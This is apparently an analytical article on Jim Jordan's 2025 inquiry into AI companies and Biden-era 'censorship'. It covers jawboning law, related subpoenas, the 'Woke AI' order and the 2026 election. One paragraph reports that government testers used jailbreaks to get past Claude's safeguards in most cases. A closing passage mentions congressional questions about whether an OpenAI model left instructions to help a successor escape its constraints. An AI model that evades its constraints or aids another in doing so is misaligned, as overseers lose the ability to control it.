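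Most of the work had little to do with politics. The American institute gave the models multiple-choice questions about laboratory biology, including some on reading DNA sequences. It set them 40 public hacking challenges, of which Claude solved 32.5% and o1 solved 45%. It also had them try to improve other AI models. Experts from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, a defendant in *Murthy*, helped with the hacking tests on o1. A committee investigator would have reason to notice the agency's name, but here it was helping to measure whether a model could break into computers.

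The safeguard tests on Claude are more relevant to the committee's theory. Testers used known tricks called jailbreaks to try to get the model to answer requests it should have refused, and in most cases they succeeded. The American team took its requests from a public collection called HarmBench (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The published version of HarmBench has a category for misinformation alongside weapons and cybercrime, so these tests may have touched on the kind of speech the committee was worried about. In *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the institutes conceded that what counts as a harmful request is "often subjective", which is close to what Jordan's staff had been saying.

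The institutes were testing whether existing safeguards worked. They did not publish a list of opinions that Claude should refuse to express, and they warned readers not to treat the results as a judgment on whether a model was fit for release. A company that learns its safeguards are easy to defeat will probably strengthen them, and its model may then refuse more, but testing safeguards in this way does not look like censorship. The two published evaluations do not show what officials said to the companies in private.

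The Trump administration kept the program, renaming the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. OpenAI has described its continuing work with the center as voluntary and concerned with national security risks, including cyber, chemical and biological ones. OpenAI has an interest in speaking well of a government partner. Still, an administration so hostile to Biden's AI policy would be unlikely to keep a testing arrangement it regarded as a cover for censorship.

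### Discrimination law and opinions

Much federal work on algorithmic discrimination did not concern what chatbots say. If an employer's software rejects qualified applicants because of their race, the employer may be breaking the Civil Rights Act of 1964. If a bank's program charges women more for the same loan, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act applies. Stopping either practice suppresses nobody's opinion, whether the decision was made by software or a human manager. Critics of the committee can fairly say that Jordan's letters treat the enforcement of old civil rights laws as an attack on speech.

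The committee answers that officials used the same words for both. This argument has some merit. The outside testers of Gemini looked for stereotypes in what the model produced, and a stereotype in a story or picture is expression, however unpleasant. Craig Aaron of Free Press Action, an advocacy group, used the phrase even more broadly when he told the February 2025 hearing that he worried about "algorithmic discrimination used to push partisan agendas or spread hate". Aaron, who was there to criticize the Trump administration, was applying it to political speech, much as Jordan feared officials would.

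*Vullo* is a useful comparison because the NRA's insurance programs did break New York law. The Court said that Vullo could pursue those violations but could not use them to punish the group's views. By the same reasoning, the government can enforce lending law against a bank's AI system but cannot threaten a lending case to make a chatbot more liberal. The committee would need evidence of such a threat. Shared vocabulary is not enough, though it is a good reason for agencies to write "unlawful denial of credit" when that is what they mean.

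### Is Jordan's inquiry a form of jawboning?

The committee argues that a company cannot freely refuse a request from someone with power over it. The same argument applies to Jordan's letters, since he could follow them with subpoenas. A company that expects Congress to read its engineers' discussions of what a model should refuse may avoid those discussions, or may change its model so that it has less to explain.

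Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* makes this argument about document demands in general. Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, told the newsletter that winning in court is often not the main aim of such letters. An investigator may find emails in which employees mock conservatives, then publish them and demand changes. Platformer calls this Jordan's "exact playbook", though it wrongly says that he subpoenaed the sixteen companies. (Its author discloses that his partner works at Anthropic, one of the recipients.)

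Jordan himself has supplied some evidence for this view. Opening the February 2025 hearing, he listed changes since his investigations began. He said that Meta had dropped its independent fact-checkers, and that an advertising alliance and Stanford's Internet Observatory were "out of business". He had accused both of these private bodies of helping censorship. He thanked the witnesses and the president for the "dramatic change", and spoke of what the committee had uncovered. Raskin told him, "You pushed them hard, Mr. Chair, to remove objective fact-checking". If Jordan measures success partly by what private organizations stop doing, AI companies have some reason to think he wants them to change what they do as well as hand over documents.

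The reply is that Congress cannot legislate about secret government pressure without finding out whether it happened. Only the companies and the agencies have the records, and the agencies have an obvious interest in keeping embarrassing ones private. Jordan's letter did not ask any company to change a model's answers. Congress has wide powers to investigate, and the Constitution largely protects its members from lawsuits over how they use them. But the Supreme Court said in *Watkins v. United States* (1957) that Congress has no power to expose people merely for the sake of exposure.

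This reply works well for messages between a company and a federal official, which are the best evidence of whether coercion took place. It is less convincing for internal debates that no official prompted, from which Congress could learn very little about government pressure but a great deal about the company's politics. Jordan could have met most of the objection by requesting only communications with officials and internal discussions of those communications.

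At the February hearing, a month before the AI letters, Raskin, a Democrat on the committee, argued that online platforms are private speakers who may exclude content under their own policies, as newspapers do. He asked Jordan to be consistent and defend people whom Elon Musk had removed from X. He also entered into the record press reports that Trump's first administration had asked Facebook and Twitter to take down posts. One report dates from June 2020, within the period covered by Jordan's AI letters.

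Raskin and his colleagues said the Trump administration was now the real danger to free speech. Steve Cohen of Tennessee expressed the Democrats' impatience, saying, "Joe Biden is gone." The day before, the White House had barred the Associated Press from the Oval Office because the agency would not adopt the name "Gulf of America". Jerrold Nadler of New York accused Brendan Carr, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, of reviving complaints against ABC, CBS and NBC but not the one against Fox.

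These charges are serious, but they do not answer the committee's question about the Biden years. Matt Taibbi, a journalist whom Republicans had often called as a witness, asked where the Democrats' concern had been when White House officials pressed Twitter to remove a critic of COVID-19 vaccines. He had a point, because someone who objects to one administration's pressure on the press should also want to know about another's pressure on technology companies.

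### Pressure from the other direction

In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, the Republican attorney general of Missouri, threatened Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because their chatbots had allegedly put Trump last when asked to rank the five most recent presidents on antisemitism. Platformer reports that Bailey suggested this might be a deceptive business practice under state law, because the companies had presented their chatbots as unbiased sources of fact. In language close to Jordan's, he demanded internal documents about "suppressing" or otherwise obscuring inputs to shape an answer.

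Bailey's letters meet more of the *Vullo* factors than any Biden administration AI document now public. He had the power to bring a case, named the legal claim, and objected to a particular answer about a particular politician. Genevieve Lakier, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told Platformer that his consumer protection authority does not let him threaten a case to change how chatbots rank Trump. Missouri had been a lead plaintiff in *Murthy*, where it complained of this sort of pressure. There is no evidence that any of the four companies changed an answer because of him, so his letters are better evidence of attempted coercion than of successful censorship.

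On 23 July 2025, Trump turned to federal purchasing instead, signing an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It tells agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires accuracy and an acknowledgment of uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The Office of Management and Budget issued guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The guidance relies largely on documents from the seller, such as a model's usage policy and a description of how it works, along with a way for users to report bad answers.

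Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, objected on the day Trump signed the order. He wrote to the heads of six companies, including xAI, which Jordan had left out (Senator Markey's office, *Markey says Trump’s AI Action Plan and Executive Order are “factually baseless”*, 2025). Markey called the order "patently unconstitutional" and urged the companies to fight it. He argued that its idea of neutrality was vague and that companies with large federal contracts would have a strong financial reason to keep their chatbots from upsetting the administration. He made the same objection to Republicans' use of "congressional investigations" to change platforms' speech. He also pointed out that Grok, xAI's chatbot, had generated a statement that its makers tried to train it to appeal to the right, and that Republicans had not investigated. Grok's statement is weak evidence of how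 it was trained, but the complaint that Republicans were selective is fair.

The order's defenders can reasonably answer that a government may choose what its own staff use, just as it may choose textbooks for a military academy. Trump wrote in the order that the government should be hesitant to regulate AI models in the private market but should not buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. A company can refuse the contract, or sell agencies a special version and leave its public chatbot alone.

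The strength of that defense depends on whether companies actually keep separate versions of their models. That month OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI each won a defense contract worth up to $200 million, and a company with that much at stake may find it simpler to adjust one model for everybody. Jordan's staff had made the same argument about European regulation, and if the danger exists there, it also exists with federal purchasing.

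## How the companies responded and whether subpoenas followed

Jordan gave the sixteen companies until 27 March 2025 to produce their records, and almost nothing is known about what they did next. None appears to have published its answer, announced a refusal or said that it had sent documents. The committee does not appear to have released an answer or used one in a report or hearing. Engadget's coverage at the time included no comment from any company.

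The companies may still have responded to Jordan privately. A company's lawyers normally deal with committee staff in private, and neither side has to disclose it. For comparison, Jordan subpoenaed eight companies in February 2025 in a separate inquiry into foreign censorship laws, and his staff did not publish their first findings from the documents until July.

By December 2026, the silence about the AI letters had lasted more than twenty months. If a company had given Jordan an email in which a White House official asked it to change a chatbot's answers, he would have had a strong reason to publish it before the November 2026 election. He probably received nothing that useful. That could be because no such email exists, because the companies sent very little, or because his staff stopped pressing them.

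At least two of the sixteen had cooperated with Jordan before. Meta said in July 2023 that it had made current and former employees available for interviews, according to Fortune. NewsBusters' *Jordan Tells Google Parent Co. to Provide Info* (2024) reports that in March 2024 Jordan asked Alphabet's lawyer for interviews with Gemini's senior product director and the director of Google's Responsible Innovation team. A Google employee spoke to committee staff the following month. However, both companies were already under subpoena for their communications with the executive branch, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Jordan Demands Documents of Renewed Big Tech and FBI Outreach* (2024). Their cooperation is therefore a poor guide to how they would respond to a letter without a subpoena.

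AI companies tend to avoid public arguments with politicians about their models. When Platformer asked OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft about the Missouri attorney general's threats over chatbots and Trump, they declined to comment or did not reply. Their reaction to that separate inquiry suggests that their silence about Jordan's letters is not a sign of defiance.

### No known subpoena about AI models

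As of July 2026, the House Judiciary Committee's list of its letters included no subpoena following up the sixteen AI letters, sent more than sixteen months earlier. Jordan moved much faster in other inquiries on the list. He subpoenaed eight health insurers 56 days after writing to them. The Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group, received a letter on 23 April 2026, a subpoena on 20 May and a threat of contempt on 25 June.

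Jordan did not always subpoena everyone he had written to. In April 2025, he and three other chairmen wrote to eight universities about possible financial collusion. The list has entries marked "Subpoena" for three of those universities, Harvard, Brown and the University of Pennsylvania, within twelve weeks of the letters. He could therefore have subpoenaed only one or two of the AI companies, but the list has no sign that he did.

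However, the list omits two subpoenas in the foreign-censorship inquiry, one to Reddit on 17 April 2025 and one to OpenAI on 5 November 2025. It could also omit a subpoena about AI models, but such a subpoena would probably have been mentioned elsewhere. Reporters covered the OpenAI subpoena on the day Jordan issued it, and committee staff cited both subpoenas in a later report.

Other records suggest the same. In December 2025, the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Congressional Investigations Quarterly* reviewed Jordan's work on censorship, covering his dealings with Google, a hearing on Europe and the November subpoena, but not the AI letters. In early December 2026, the four latest press releases on the front page of the House Judiciary Committee Republicans' website were from October and November, and three were about sanctuary policies on immigration.

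The lack of a subpoena would fit full cooperation by all sixteen companies, since a chairman has no reason to subpoena a company that sends what he asks for. It therefore doesn't show that the inquiry failed, though it does suggest that Jordan never thought the AI records were worth the trouble of a subpoena.

Two other inquiries did involve subpoenas:

| | AI letters | YouTube subpoena | Foreign-censorship subpoenas |
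|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 13 March 2025 | 6 March 2025 | 26 February to 5 November 2025 |
| Recipients | Sixteen AI companies | Alphabet | Ten companies |
| Main subject | Biden officials and AI models | Biden officials and users' posts | Foreign governments and online speech |
| Public result | None known | Google's letter of September 2025 | Thousands of documents, some quoted in committee reports |

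### The YouTube subpoena and Google's letter

Jordan subpoenaed Alphabet, which owns Google and YouTube, a week before he wrote to the AI companies. The subpoena is easy to confuse with the AI letters because it also sought records of dealings with the Biden administration and described moderation in the same words. According to Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Gets House GOP Subpoena on Alleged Censorship* (2025), the documents were due on 28 March, one day after the deadline in the AI letters.

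Jordan told Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that the committee already had documents showing that the government "successfully pressured YouTube to censor certain lawful content", including videos that broke none of YouTube's rules. The quotation comes from MediaPost's *Jim Jordan Demands Input From Google About White House 'Censorship'*. Jordan did not claim to have similar documents about AI models, which may explain why Alphabet received a subpoena about YouTube and a letter about AI.

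Google answered on 23 September 2025. Techdirt's *Jim Jordan Celebrates Google Caving To His Pressure* (2025) quotes the main passages. Google wrote that senior Biden officials had "conducted repeated and sustained outreach" and pressed it about COVID-19 posts that did not violate its policies. It said the administration had "created a political atmosphere" meant to influence platforms, and that it was "unacceptable and wrong" for any government to try to dictate how the company moderates content. But Google said it had continued to develop and enforce its policies "independently".

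Jordan's committee treated Google's letter as a victory. The House Judiciary Committee's *Press Releases* credited his oversight with Google's commitment to let creators return if YouTube had removed them for political speech on subjects such as COVID-19 and elections. Jordan also celebrated Google's statement that YouTube "has not and will not" give fact-checkers power to act on or label content, though Google was only promising to continue an existing practice.

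Mike Masnick argued in the Techdirt article that Google had admitted almost nothing. He reasoned that officials had not coerced Google, since it could refuse their requests and did. He also thought it absurd for Google to condemn governments that dictate moderation while changing its own moderation to suit Jordan.

Masnick is right that Google does not concede coercion in the letter, but he reads too much into "independently". Google did not say it had refused every request, and a company can enforce its own policies while officials influence how strictly it does so. The letter is good evidence that officials kept pressing Google about lawful posts, as Mark Zuckerberg had said they pressed Meta. It does not show whether YouTube removed any particular video because of that pressure.

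Raskin attacked the letter on different grounds. According to MoFo, which does not name Google, he called it a "coerced confession" that contradicted earlier testimony by employees, and noted that it came within days of a settlement with President Trump. The timing is a good reason to be cautious about Google's wording, since the company had an obvious interest in pleasing Republicans that month, but it does not show that the statements were false.

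The disputed passages concern what users posted on YouTube, and Google did not say in them that anyone had pressed it about Gemini, so we can learn little about AI from any of this.

### The foreign-censorship subpoenas

In the third inquiry, Jordan wanted to know whether foreign governments were making American companies suppress speech in the United States. He subpoenaed Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Rumble, TikTok and X in February 2025, Reddit in April and OpenAI in November. In his February announcement, he said he also wanted to know whether the Biden administration had "aided or abetted" the foreign governments. This overlaps with the AI letters, in which he asked about foreign governments working with the executive branch.

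The House Judiciary Committee said the subpoenas were necessary so that companies could disclose documents "without interference by foreign governments". A company that voluntarily hands over a European regulator's emails may get into trouble in Europe, and a subpoena lets it say that it had no choice. So the subpoenas partly protected the companies, and they don't necessarily mean that Jordan had met resistance.

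The OpenAI subpoena sought the company's communications with foreign governments, so it did not enforce the March request for records about the Biden administration. It is the easiest subpoena to mistake for a follow-up to the March letters, because OpenAI had received one and the subpoena concerned its chatbot. Jordan was worried that rules in the European Union, Britain and Brazil might limit what Americans can say on AI and other platforms, according to Bloomberg Law's *Key House Republican Presses OpenAI's CEO Over Foreign Rules* (2025). MLex's *US House Judiciary Chair Jordan subpoenas OpenAI's communications to foreign governments* (2025) adds that ChatGPT is considered a "very large online platform" under the EU's Digital Services Act, which allows regulators to fine a company up to six percent of its global revenue.

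On 16 March 2026 Jordan sent reminders to ten companies. Six of them had also received AI letters: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other four were Reddit, Rumble, TikTok and xAI, which by then owned X. The other ten recipients of the AI letters, including Anthropic and Nvidia, do not appear in this inquiry.

Jordan wrote to TikTok after Politico reported that EU officials were moving their discussions to an encrypted app with self-deleting messages. In the letter, published by the House Judiciary Committee (2026), he said the subpoena was "continuing in nature" and covered those messages too. TikTok had to produce its communications with foreign governments about censorship rules, and its internal discussions of what those governments had sent. This demand is much narrower than the one in the AI letters, because it covers internal records only if they relate to something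 an official wrote.

The House Judiciary Committee said in March 2026 that the companies had produced "thousands" of documents. It gave no figures for individual companies, so we do not know how many, if any, came from OpenAI.

Committee staff used these documents in two reports on European regulation. The summary of the House Judiciary Committee's *The Foreign Censorship Threat* (2025) is about social media and mentions AI only in footnotes, one of which quotes Meta's rule that its standards also apply to AI-generated posts. The summary of the House Judiciary Committee's *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026) does discuss AI, objecting to EU election guidelines that ask platforms to reduce the reach of "generative AI content" depicting disinformation. That request concerns AI output that people post rather than what AI models will say. No heading in the table of contents mentions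 AI models, and the summary quotes nothing from OpenAI. The committee's next report on foreign censorship, in April 2026, concerned Brazil and social media companies, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *New Report Reveals the Extent of the Brazilian Censorship Regime's Threat* (2026).

The 2026 report includes the kind of evidence that the AI inquiry lacks. In June 2023, Google staff wrote in internal emails that the company did not "really have a choice" about taking part in the EU's supposedly voluntary code on disinformation. A month later, Google signed the White House's voluntary commitments on AI. A similar email about those commitments would greatly strengthen Jordan's case, but the committee has not published one. The two situations also differed, because the European Commission was about to enforce a law with very large fines and the White House had no such law.

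House Judiciary Committee Democrats also dispute the staff's account of Europe. Their *Debunking Republicans' Misleading Report on the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA)* compares the act to American laws that require companies to remove child sexual abuse material and copyrighted work. The comparison fits the parts of the act about illegal content, but the emails about the disinformation code concern speech that is often legal. The Republican staff are selective too. They list "populist rhetoric" and "political satire" among the subjects of an EU handbook for moderators, but mention only in a footnote that the handbook is about violent extremism.

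### What the 2026 election changes

*Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) notes that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and will take control and gain subpoena power on 3 January 2027. Jordan will then lose the chairmanship, and Raskin will probably succeed him.

A House committee's subpoenas expire at the end of each two-year Congress. A federal appeals court said so in 2008, in a case about the House Judiciary Committee's subpoena to Harriet Miers, a former White House lawyer. A new committee that wants the same records has to issue a new subpoena or get the House to continue the old dispute. The foreign-censorship subpoenas will therefore lapse in January unless the new majority renews them, even though Jordan described them as continuing.

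The AI letters have no legal force, and a reluctant company's main reason to answer was the possibility that Jordan would follow them with subpoenas. In the minority, Republicans can keep writing to companies but cannot compel a reply. Any records the companies have already sent belong to the House under its rules and stay there. A Democratic chairman could look through them and publish whatever Jordan chose not to.

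No Democrat appears to have announced plans to continue, close or review the AI inquiry. Before the election, Democrats talked mostly about investigating accusations against Trump and his family, according to *Democrats lay out investigation priorities if they retake the House* (Green, 2026). In late November several promised to investigate Nvidia, one of the sixteen companies Jordan wrote to, but over export controls and the return of its chief executive. In early December Raskin and Senator Richard Blumenthal challenged Trump's executive order on federal contractors, according to *Raskin and Blumenthal Fire the First Shot of the Democrat Investigation Wars* (Charles, 2026).

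Democrats have asked about other AI issues. In August 2026 a group of them sent OpenAI 23 questions, including whether one of its models had left instructions to help the next one escape its constraints. *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they also wanted AI executives to testify under oath, but that only the Republican speaker could arrange it. In October the House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026) published a letter asking Trump whether he had used Grok for official advice. They told him that the law required him to preserve his staff's official exchanges with chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. From January, Democrats will be able to subpoena the companies that make those chatbots, and could use Jordan's wording to ask about the companies' dealings with the Trump administration.
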